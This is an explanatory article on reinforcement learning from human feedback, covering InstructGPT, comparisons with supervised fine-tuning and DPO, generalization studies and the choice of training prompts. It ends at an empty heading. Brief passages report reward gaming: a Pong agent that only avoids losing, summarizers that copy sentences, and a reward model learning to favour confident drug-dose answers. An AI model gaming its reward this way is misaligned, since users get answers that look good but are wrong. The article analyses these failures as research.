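# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Fine-Tuning Language Models to Answer Accurately Across Many Kinds of Input

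## What RLHF is and the problem it was built to solve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and can then score answers that nobody has judged. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model by trial and error so that its answers score higher. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the core objective as maximizing a stand-in for human preferences while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

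OpenAI and DeepMind researchers introduced the modern form of RLHF in 2017, testing it on simulated robots and video games. Its best-known early use in language models was InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI used it because a language model that has only been through its main training may contain the information a user needs and still fail to give it.

### Predicting text and answering a person

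A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, a program picks one according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. In pretraining, the model learns to make these predictions from text, much of it from the web. Lambert reports that this text often amounts to 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

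Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Lambert gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model correctly produces George W. Bush, but then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, which is plausible web prose that no user asked for.

Sometimes the continuation contains no answer at all. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time, might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing more phrases like the request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, gives a similar example in French. Asked for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. Ouyang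 and colleagues chose their prompts to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples are little evidence of how often it happened. On a web page, one writing assignment often follows another, so a list of assignments is a good prediction. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from safely doing what the user wants.

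The easiest remedy is a better prompt. A few-shot prompt puts several worked examples ahead of the user's request, so that the most likely continuation is another answer of the same kind. This leaves the model unchanged, but someone has to find a prompt that works. For GPT-3, two InstructGPT researchers held a competition in which each spent an hour searching, and the team kept the prompt whose answers scored highest with their reward model.

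Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) goes further and changes the model. People write example answers, and the model is trained on them, token by token, until it answers in that manner by default. But SFT still trains the model to make human-written text probable, which is different from making its answers good. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons for the difference. Training can penalize an invented fact and an odd choice of synonym equally, because both depart from the example. The model also has to assign probability to every example, including the poor ones. Finally, the model always continues human-written text in training but continues its own text in use, so its output can drift into text unlike anything it was trained on.

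Comparing finished answers avoids part of this problem. The judge sees what the model wrote and, if they notice an invented fact, can penalize it far more heavily than a clumsy phrase. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt did better, SFT did better still, and reinforcement learning on the comparisons did best.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes RLHF as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. The whole procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, which leaves little room to teach new skills. RLHF can therefore improve accuracy by making a model give the better of the answers it can already produce, but it is a poor way to supply knowledge that pretraining left out.

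### Policy, reward and reward model

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and a *reward* is a number that measures how well an action turned out. Lambert illustrates both with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, and the possible actions are turning the heater on or off. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, turning the heater on when the room is cold brings more reward, so the policy settles on it.

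For a language model, the situation is a prompt *x* and the action is a complete answer *y*. The policy is the language model, written π(*y* | *x*), which gives the probability of answer *y* given prompt *x*. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For example, if the first token of a two-token answer has a probability of 0.5, and the second has a probability of 0.4 given the first, the whole answer has a probability of 0.2. Training on rewards shifts probability from some answers to others. In the standard setup, each round consists of one prompt, one answer and one score, and the answer does not affect which prompt comes next.

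A thermostat's reward can come from a thermometer, but no instrument measures the quality of an explanation or a short story. People are too slow to score every attempt, since InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 256,000 answers. RLHF therefore uses a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one the judge preferred. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's answers rather than the judges, so its mistakes become part of what the policy learns.

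### What counts as an accurate answer

Language models get questions with a right answer, such as "Who built the Statue of Liberty?", but OpenAI's customers also sent many requests without one, such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Accuracy across both kinds of input is the share that get an acceptable answer. An answer is acceptable if it is correct or, where there is no right answer, if a competent, informed evaluator would judge it good.

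OpenAI gave its evaluators three criteria for that judgment. A *helpful* answer does what the user intended, even if the question was badly worded, and does not ramble. A *truthful* answer is accurate, does not mislead, and refutes any false premise in the question. A *harmless* answer causes no physical, psychological or social harm. For close calls, evaluators were to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant helping them with the task.

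These criteria can conflict, and OpenAI ranked them differently in training and evaluation. Labelers (the people who compare answers) put helpfulness first when producing training data. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, the criteria Ouyang and colleagues said they really cared about. The reward model was therefore trained on a different standard from the one used to judge the finished policy. How strongly a labeler's preference indicates that an answer is acceptable depends on the instructions and on what the labeler can check.

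### From robots to summaries

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognize good behavior but cannot easily demonstrate it, such as moving a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. Their judges watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the system close to what reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where the system used 5,500 comparisons. It matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but never got past the first level of Qbert. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in under an hour, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip.

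In the same experiments, the reward model captured only part of the true goal when the team gathered all its comparisons at the start of training. As a result, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up extremely long, repetitive volleys.

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For stylistic tasks, such as continuing a passage in a cheerful tone, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarization was less successful. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the team called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble.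 Labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones, but liked them no better than a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences. Some labelers apparently treated copying, an easy way to avoid errors, as a quick sign that a summary was accurate, and the models may well have learned to copy as a result.

Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with larger models and closer supervision of the labelers, using posts from the discussion site Reddit. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time. Part of the advantage came from the tuned models' longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about 5 percentage points. After the correction, people still preferred the summaries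 of the 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time. That model also summarized news articles nearly as well as the reference summaries did, with no training on news.

### InstructGPT and the move to many tasks

A Reddit summarizer handles one kind of input, and its summaries are judged only by how faithfully they convey the post to someone who cannot read it. A general assistant receives questions, code, unfinished stories and letters to rewrite, each with its own standard of quality. A labeling rule that improves one kind of answer can make another worse. Some kinds of prompt will be rare in the training data or missing from it, and tuning on the common kinds may damage skills the base model already had. All of these problems arose in training InstructGPT.

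OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the models in three steps.

1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. **Comparisons.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking of four answers yields 6 preference pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the reward model had far more pairs than prompts to learn from.
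3. **Reinforcement learning.** About 31,000 customer prompts served as practice material, with no human labels attached. The policy answered, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy towards higher scores. A penalty kept it near the reference model, a frozen copy from before this step.

Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answer in 85% of comparisons with plain GPT-3 and 71% of comparisons with GPT-3 given a few-shot prompt. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the models had not merely learned the preferences of the labelers who trained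 them.

A win rate is relative, however, so the winning answer can still be wrong. Closed-domain tasks such as summarization allow a more direct measure of error, because the answer should contain only information given in the prompt. On these tasks, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

The breadth of the training data mattered more than its size. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the large GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both models also performed slightly worse than the one trained only on the 13,000 demonstration prompts. The public collections lean towards tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted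 open-ended writing. The collections lacked *coverage*, which is the degree to which the prompts and answers used in training represent those that occur in deployment.

InstructGPT also handled some kinds of input badly. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The team suspected that its training set held too few prompts with false premises for it to learn to reject them. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. This was probably because labelers were told to reward humility about what one knows, which is useful mainly on harder questions. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the third step recovered much of the loss, but not all of it. Code and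 languages other than English were rare in the tuning data, but InstructGPT could often answer questions about code, and it followed instructions in other languages, though it often replied in English.

These results are from 2022, and developers have long since replaced the models tested. Assistants in 2026 still go through preference training, but it is now one of several stages. Lambert describes recipes that combine it with much larger rounds of supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

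## When to use RLHF instead of prompting or imitation

In prompting, people write instructions. In SFT, they write example answers, usually thousands of them, and in RLHF, they compare answers that a model has written. If a prompt alone produces acceptable answers, it is the sensible choice, because it takes little work and is easy to replace. Choosing between SFT and RLHF is harder, since both take a lot of human time. RLHF usually follows SFT, so in practice developers are deciding whether to stop after SFT or continue to RLHF.

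### What people can judge but not write

People can judge answers that they could not write themselves. Many readers would notice that a summary had missed the point of a story, but fewer could write a good summary of the same length. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, give the example of toxic text, which is probably easier to spot than to avoid producing entirely. Judging can also be faster than writing, and it lets a model do better than the best answer its judges could have written.

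Human judgments can also help train a model on more prompts than written answers can, because the reward model can score answers to prompts that nobody has labeled. When Kirk and colleagues trained a summarizer, SFT required a human summary for every Reddit post, while reinforcement learning used only the posts. This makes the supply of training prompts practically unlimited, but the scores may become less reliable as the prompts differ more from the ones people judged.

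*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT as much less compute-intensive and more stable than reinforcement learning, which has to generate and score new answers throughout training. RLHF is therefore worth the extra compute only if it produces better answers, particularly on inputs unlike the training examples.

### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

Kirk and colleagues ran the main early test of this. They started from LLaMA 7B, a Meta base model with 7 billion parameters, and compared SFT with RLHF. They also tried best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and a program returns the one with the highest reward-model score. Best-of-16 uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, so it helps show how much of any improvement comes from the reward model alone.

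The summarization models were trained on Reddit posts and then tested on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The instruction-following models came from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, and were trained on machine-written instructions. They were tested on two unfamiliar sets. AlpacaEval mixed instructions from several public collections. Sequential Instructions was harder because each prompt had several linked steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and then explaining the choice.

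GPT-4 compared each method's answers with reference answers, and the win rate is how often it preferred the method's answer. The generalization gap is the win rate on familiar inputs minus the win rate on unfamiliar ones. The team plotted these results without printing the percentages, but the ranking of the methods is clear.

| Unfamiliar test set | Win rate, highest first | Generalization gap |
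|---|---|---|
| News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Sequential Instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

RLHF beat SFT everywhere, but mostly because it was already ahead on familiar inputs. Its performance clearly dropped less than SFT's only on Sequential Instructions. In direct comparisons of the models' answers, the win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 against SFT were about 3.5 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions, a slightly more favorable result. Kirk and colleagues call the evidence on generalization "mixed" once they allow for performance on familiar inputs. They suggest that RLHF helps most when new inputs differ greatly from familiar ones, as they usually do for a chatbot open to the public.

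The reward model agreed with human preferences on 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons. People also agree with one another less often about news summaries, so the reward model may have judged them almost as well as it judged Reddit summaries. Best-of-16 still fell as much as SFT did on news, so its weakness there seems to have come from the model that wrote the candidate summaries, not the reward model that chose among them.

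The win rates are only as reliable as GPT-4's judgments. On existing comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as often as the judges agreed with each other. Two people also labeled answers to 25 inputs from each summarization test set. On the news articles, GPT-4 gave the RLHF model a win rate of 24% and the SFT model 8%, while the human labelers gave both 30%. A sample of 25 is too small to settle whether RLHF is better on news, but it makes RLHF's lead there less certain than it appears in the main results.

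RLHF also made the summaries more alike. The team drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much their wording and meaning varied. In a parallel experiment with Meta's OPT models, the score for varied wording at 6.7 billion parameters fell from 0.79 after SFT to 0.07 after RLHF, and the score for varied meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Variety across summaries of different posts fell far less, and at that model size it did not fall on either measure. Strengthening the penalty that held the policy near the SFT model reduced variety further and generally made the summaries worse.

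RLHF's reduced output variety matters little when someone wants one good summary. It matters more when a novelist asks for ten different openings, or when a program generates many answers to raise the chance that one is right. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be preferable for such uses.

### Why a reward model helps at all

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why training a reward model first often works better, even though it adds no new human judgment.

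In theory the two routes can be equivalent. If a policy gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.2, we can read this as a forecast that judges will prefer the first answer 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% of the time. In its simplest form, without a reference model, direct training adjusts the policy until such forecasts fit the recorded judgments as well as possible.

A reward model *r* makes forecasts of the same kind from the difference between two scores:

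P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)))

If reinforcement learning maximizes the score plus a bonus for keeping answers varied, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)). Putting those probabilities into the first calculation reproduces the reward model's forecasts. So if the policy and the reward model can represent the same forecasts, and training finds the best fit each time, both routes produce the same policy. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for training with a reference model.

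They found a different answer in their experiments, which used Pythia, a family of small open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. The reward model and the directly trained policy started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same human comparisons. To train a policy using the reward model, the team sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and used the top and bottom ones as a new preference pair. They then ran DPO on the new pairs with the same settings as before, so only the training data differed.

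The policy trained on fresh samples won more often when GPT-4o judged. Its advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the team cut the number of human comparisons. A policy already trained with DPO improved further when a reward model trained on the same comparisons scored its new samples. To check that the policies had not just learned to produce answers that GPT-4o favors, the team also calculated the training objective, and the policy trained on fresh samples still did better.

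### Six explanations for the advantage

Swamy and colleagues doubt, on theoretical grounds, that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, even though they show the mistakes the current model makes. The samples are scored by a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so the scores add no new human judgments. Given the reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling from the current one.

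The gap may also arise because direct training fails to keep the policy close enough to the reference model when the preference pairs have poor coverage. The team accepts that this contributes. But earlier researchers had added an explicit penalty to DPO without closing the whole gap, and both training methods in these experiments kept the policy close in the same way.

Extra samples might also make a good policy easier to find, even if the existing samples already determine which policy is best. To test this, the team added posts from the SFT data, nearly tripling the number of training examples, but the win rate barely changed.

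Another explanation is that reward models might make better use of varied data. To test this, the team built a narrow training set in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. On this set, training on fresh samples from the SFT model only matched direct training. Fresh samples from the DPO policy still improved on direct training, which this explanation would not predict.

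A fifth explanation is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers. The team found that they do, since an ordinary reward model was better than a policy used as a scorer at picking good summaries from new samples. But the reward model was also better on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind. Both models had started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same data, so the team still had to explain that difference.

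The surviving hypothesis is that a checker is simpler to learn than a generator. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A model can recognize a good route by learning only that the route should reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it has to know which way to turn at every point. Neural networks often learn simple rules from fewer examples than complicated ones, so limited preference data may be enough to train a good checker but not a good generator. Reinforcement learning then searches a smaller set of policies, limited to those that would be best under some fairly simple reward.

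If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than generating. The team tested this in two ways. First, they had the model write two-word summaries, which removed most of the difficulty of composing text. Fresh samples then raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. Second, they used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary reappears in the same order. A model could predict that reward well only if it knew the reference summary for each post, in which case it could simply write that summary. Fresh samples did not improve the policy, but another round of direct training did, so the policy still had room to improve.

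A much smaller reward model also chose among samples about as well as one the size of the policy, which fits the idea that judging summaries is easier than writing them. This evidence all comes from one task and one family of small models. If the explanation holds more widely, RLHF should help a lot with an essay that is easy to judge but hard to write, and only a little with an obscure factual question, where a judge needs to know the answer to recognize it.

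### The dispute over memorization

A second line of research compares reinforcement learning with imitation on tasks where a program checks the answer. These experiments use *verifiable rewards* instead of human preferences and a reward model, so they provide only indirect evidence about RLHF.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to reach 24 using four cards. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". Each task had a text version and a version with images. The card scores below are success rates, and the navigation scores are the share of correct steps.

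| Task under the new rules | Starting model | After more RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

In every case, reinforcement learning improved results and further SFT made them worse, though the improvement on the card task was only about three points. Chu and colleagues still needed some SFT first to teach the model a stable answer format. Without that format, reinforcement learning did not achieve its gains.

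Lin and colleagues reproduced the collapse and traced it to the training prompts. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In one test, they instructed the model to answer with numbers, but the scoring program accepted only the words from training, such as "up" and "down". The model scored almost as well as on the original task. It had learned to ignore the instructions because they had never changed during training.

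They then varied the instructions by naming the four moves in each Sokoban example with new random words and explaining what the words meant. After this training, the SFT model did far better with unseen instructions and about as well as before on the original task. For harder puzzles, such as larger grids or five cards, examples with worked reasoning helped more than answers alone. With both varied instructions and worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning.

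The worked examples, however, came from models trained with reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues first trained another model on each task this way, sampled 16 solutions to each problem and kept the correct ones. Because imitation was copying solutions that reinforcement learning had already found, the result is good evidence about what SFT can learn but weaker evidence that a developer can do without reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also limit their claim to decision-making tasks and did not test open-ended writing. A later paper on models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), still treats the weaker generalization of SFT as a problem and tries to fix it by filtering the training data.

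Tuning on one kind of input can also damage a model's answers to others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They ran dozens of versions each with SFT and reinforcement learning, and compared the two methods at equal performance on the new task. Scores on unrelated tests of knowledge, coding and instruction-following hardly changed after reinforcement learning but fell after SFT, most sharply for the models trained on mathematics. The reward depended only on whether an answer succeeded, and the team applied no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

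Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the starting model and the tuned one, which measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved. KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the smaller shift under reinforcement learning to its use of *on-policy* answers, which are sampled from the current model. Training can reinforce only answers the model already produces with some frequency, so it tends to settle on a solution close to the starting model. SFT pulls the model towards the answers people supplied, even if they are far from what the model would produce.

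SFT can also keep a model close to its existing behavior. In the image experiment, SFT on the set of correct labels nearest to that behavior caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. These findings and Lin and colleagues' result suggest that much of the dispute is about which answers the model learns from. Reinforcement learning finds suitable answers during training, whereas SFT needs someone to supply them.

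Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, rewarded a model for writing answers close in meaning to human-written examples, as measured by a separate program. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way had a win rate of 26.34% on AlpacaEval, against 21.01% after ordinary SFT on the same examples. SFT followed by the new method reached 30.73%. However, SFT alone did better on one coding test. No one judged the model's answers during training, so some of the benefit usually credited to preference data may come from letting a model learn from its own attempts.

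### A bound on performance with new prompts

There is some theoretical reason to expect a policy trained on enough prompts to do well on new ones. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, measure a policy by its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the trained policy falls short of the best possible one by at most an amount of order *n*^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, where *n* is the number of training prompts. Four times as many prompts would therefore roughly halve this bound. If training stops after *T* steps of gradient ascent, the bound has an additional term of order *T*^(−1/4).

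The proof depends on stability, meaning that replacing one training prompt with another should barely change how the trained policy performs on any prompt. To show this, Li and colleagues assume that a fixed list of numerical features describes every prompt and answer, and that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. They also need feature coverage, which requires that as the training set grows, the part of any new example that no combination of the training examples' features can reproduce shrinks toward zero.

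The bound assumes that the true rewards are known, so it leaves out the errors of a learned reward model, which are a central difficulty in practice. It also treats the training prompts as a random sample of those the model will later receive, so it gives no guarantee for a public chatbot whose users ask about subjects the developer never sampled. The bound doesn't guarantee that each added prompt will help, and Swamy and colleagues saw almost no benefit when they added posts of the kind they already had.

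### Where RLHF is the wrong tool

SFT is usually enough for a narrow task with plenty of correct examples, such as copying invoice details into a fixed form. The inputs in use resemble those in training, so RLHF's advantage on unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to justify the extra work. Developers should still vary the wording of the instructions, because Lin and colleagues' first models completely ignored instructions that never changed. If a stronger model can already do the task, its checked answers can serve as the examples.

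When a program can check every answer, a reward model introduces errors for no benefit. The reward model that Kirk and colleagues trained disagreed with the human choice in about a quarter of Reddit comparisons. A test that runs code, or compares a sum with its known result, does not depend on anyone's preferences. But it may miss problems it was not written to detect, such as code that nobody can maintain, so human judgment is still useful where those problems matter.

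RLHF does most harm when the judges cannot tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose two answers recommend different doses of a drug, and the judges have no medical training. They may choose the clearer or more confident answer, and the reward model will then learn to score clarity and confidence. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would only make the model match that preference more closely. The developer needs judges who know the subject, or reference material that lets the existing judges check the dose. If neither is available, a pharmacist could write a smaller set of correct answers for the model to imitate.

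## Choosing the prompts

The choice of prompts matters because the developer can count on improvement only for the kinds of prompt in the training set, although a model tuned on one kind of request may still handle others well.

RLHF uses prompts for both comparisons and reinforcement learning. A developer can use only as many comparison prompts as the judges have time for, while the reinforcement learning prompts need no human labels. The two sets can differ in size, but they should cover the same subjects. If legal questions appear only in the reinforcement learning set, the reward model must score legal answers based on judgments about other subjects. The policy gets no training in writing legal answers if the questions appear only in the comparisons, even though the reward model learns to score such answers.

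### Where prompts come from

Records of real use are the best guide to what people will ask, but a new product has none. OpenAI began with prompts written by its labelers because GPT-3's users seldom sent it plain instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked the labelers for three kinds of prompts: a varied set of any tasks they liked, instructions with several worked examples each, and tasks based on uses described in applications for access. To protect the applicants, a separate labeler first reduced the applications to vague task descriptions.

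OpenAI tuned an early model on this material, released it, and collected the prompts that customers typed into its Playground, a web page for trying out models. In the final training sets, labelers wrote 89% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 20% for comparisons, and none for reinforcement learning.

Even the customer prompts were an incomplete sample of real use. OpenAI left out requests from customers' live products because it could more easily get informed consent in the Playground, where an alert told users that their prompts might be used for training. Labelers also skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear, although a deployed assistant has to respond to them.

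A developer without customers can take prompts from public collections. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes a small preference dataset built from 4,000 prompts in a public pool called UltraFeedback. The sample included 1,200 prompts from the academic collection FLAN, 900 from Evol-Instruct (instructions that a language model has rewritten to make them harder), 700 from machine-written conversations, 700 from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and 500 from FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises. InstructGPT handled false premises badly, and a developer who finds a weakness like this in testing can add prompts that target it.

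Synthetic prompts are cheap to produce, but they may not resemble what people write. Translated prompts can have the same problem. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's raters found translated prompts unnatural, so the company had native speakers write hundreds of test prompts in each supported language.

### Cleaning and splitting the set

Raw logs contain many nearly identical prompts, often because a customer's program sends the same template with different text in it. Ouyang and colleagues removed duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long opening. They also kept at most 200 prompts per user, so that no single user could dominate the mix, and removed training prompts that contained personally identifiable information.

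A few subjects can dominate a log even when many users contribute. *Olmo 3* (2025), an account of how the Allen Institute for AI built its open models, gives an example from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations. In an intermediate set of 57,819 chat prompts, four characters from one video game appeared 4,560 times, mostly because users like role-play. The team kept at most ten prompts for each character. From the data for supervised fine-tuning, it also removed or thinned out basic greetings and requests for images, which the model could not produce.

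The developer then sets some prompts aside for testing. OpenAI put all of each user's prompts in either the training set or the test set. Splitting the prompts at random would have put similar prompts from the same user in both sets, and the test score would then have overstated how well the model served new users.

Public tests can leak into training too. *Olmo 3* removed a training example if it contained at least half of a test question's eight-token runs. The 4,000-prompt dataset excludes questions from TruthfulQA, a common test of factual accuracy. Its prompts were split before any answers were generated, so that all answers to a prompt stayed on the same side of the split.

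### InstructGPT's mix and the academic collections

OpenAI's contractors sorted the customer prompts used for comparisons into ten categories. The last column of the table shows how many prompts each category would have in a set of 30,000 with the same proportions. Reinforcement learning used close to that many prompts, in a similar mix.

| Category | Example | Share | Per 30,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
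| Generation | Write a story about a bear at the beach | 45.6% | 13,680 |
| Open question answering | Explain how to differentiate the sine function | 12.4% | 3,720 |
| Brainstorming | Suggest ten science fiction books | 11.2% | 3,360 |
| Chat | Continue a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot | 8.4% | 2,520 |
| Rewriting | Make a formal text more light-hearted | 6.6% | 1,980 |
| Summarization | Summarize a text for a second-grader | 4.2% | 1,260 |
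| Classification | Rate how sarcastic a text is | 3.5% | 1,050 |
| Other | Continue an unfinished phrase | 3.5% | 1,050 |
| Closed question answering | Give the moral of a supplied story | 2.6% | 780 |
| Extraction | List the place names in an article | 1.9% | 570 |

Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the model tuned on FLAN 78% of the time and to the one tuned on T0 79% of the time, partly because those collections poorly covered what OpenAI's customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of the customers' prompts, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues add that a collection built from academic datasets can hardly match the variety of real users' requests.

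The two win rates overstate the effect of the prompts, however, because InstructGPT had also been trained with reinforcement learning and the other two models had not. OpenAI's SFT model is a fairer comparison because, like the FLAN and T0 models, it had learned only by imitation. Labelers preferred the FLAN model's answers to the SFT model's 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8% of the time. These models were still trained on different example answers as well as different prompts. The test prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, which favored models trained on similar requests. A developer whose users mostly want text classified might find FLAN the better source of prompts.

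Ouyang and colleagues recommended combining the two kinds of data for the broadest instruction-following model. The *Olmo 3* team did this when preference-tuning its reasoning model, taking 19,660 of its 200,000 prompts from FLAN.

### Rare requests and the cost of adding more

Suppose questions about drug doses make up 0.1% of real use. A representative sample of 30,000 prompts contains 30 of them, which is very few for a subject where mistakes are dangerous. The developer could raise their share to 1%, or 300 prompts. If the total stays at 30,000, the other categories lose 270 prompts in total. Each shrinks by 0.9%, so generation falls from 13,680 prompts to about 13,557.

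Making room for one rare category takes few prompts from the rest, but a general assistant has many such categories. Raising twenty of them from 0.1% to 1% would take 5,400 prompts from the rest, a cut of about 18%. If the developer has only the original 30 questions about doses, filling 300 places means using each one ten times, which increases their weight but adds no variety.

The extra prompts can also lower overall accuracy. If they raise accuracy on dose questions by 20 percentage points, they add 0.02 points to accuracy across all real use, and a loss of just over 0.02 points on everything else cancels that gain. The developer may still want the extra prompts, since a wrong dose does more harm than a dull story, but average accuracy will not show the benefit.

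InstructGPT's data contained few prompts in languages other than English. A language-detection program classified about 96% of the prompts as English, and the team thought the true figure might be 99% or more. If the reinforcement learning set had the same proportions, the other 4% would be about 1,250 prompts in at least 20 languages, or about 60 per language on average. At 1%, the average would be about 15. Apple, whose models serve users in many countries, deliberately sampled English and multilingual datasets in a ratio of 80 to 20.

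Experiments can show how much adding a category of prompts hurts performance on other tasks. In tests of supervised fine-tuning, the *Olmo 3* team started from 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. Adding examples with precise instructions raised the score on IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. IFEval checks whether answers obey explicit constraints such as a word limit. Every dataset the team tried helped on at least one test, so the final mix included some of each.

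The same thing happened in reinforcement learning, where training only on precise instructions raised scores on IFEval but lowered them on AlpacaEval, which has more general requests. Training on a mix of mathematics, code, precise instructions and chat preserved the IFEval gains and kept AlpacaEval scores high. The mixed run earned less reward during training than the single-subject runs, but did about as well or better on the final tests. The team's final set of 104,869 prompts was 29% precise instructions, 29% mathematics, 22% code and 20% chat. Those proportions suited a reasoning model and differed greatly from the mix of everyday requests that OpenAI received.

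### Whether more prompts help

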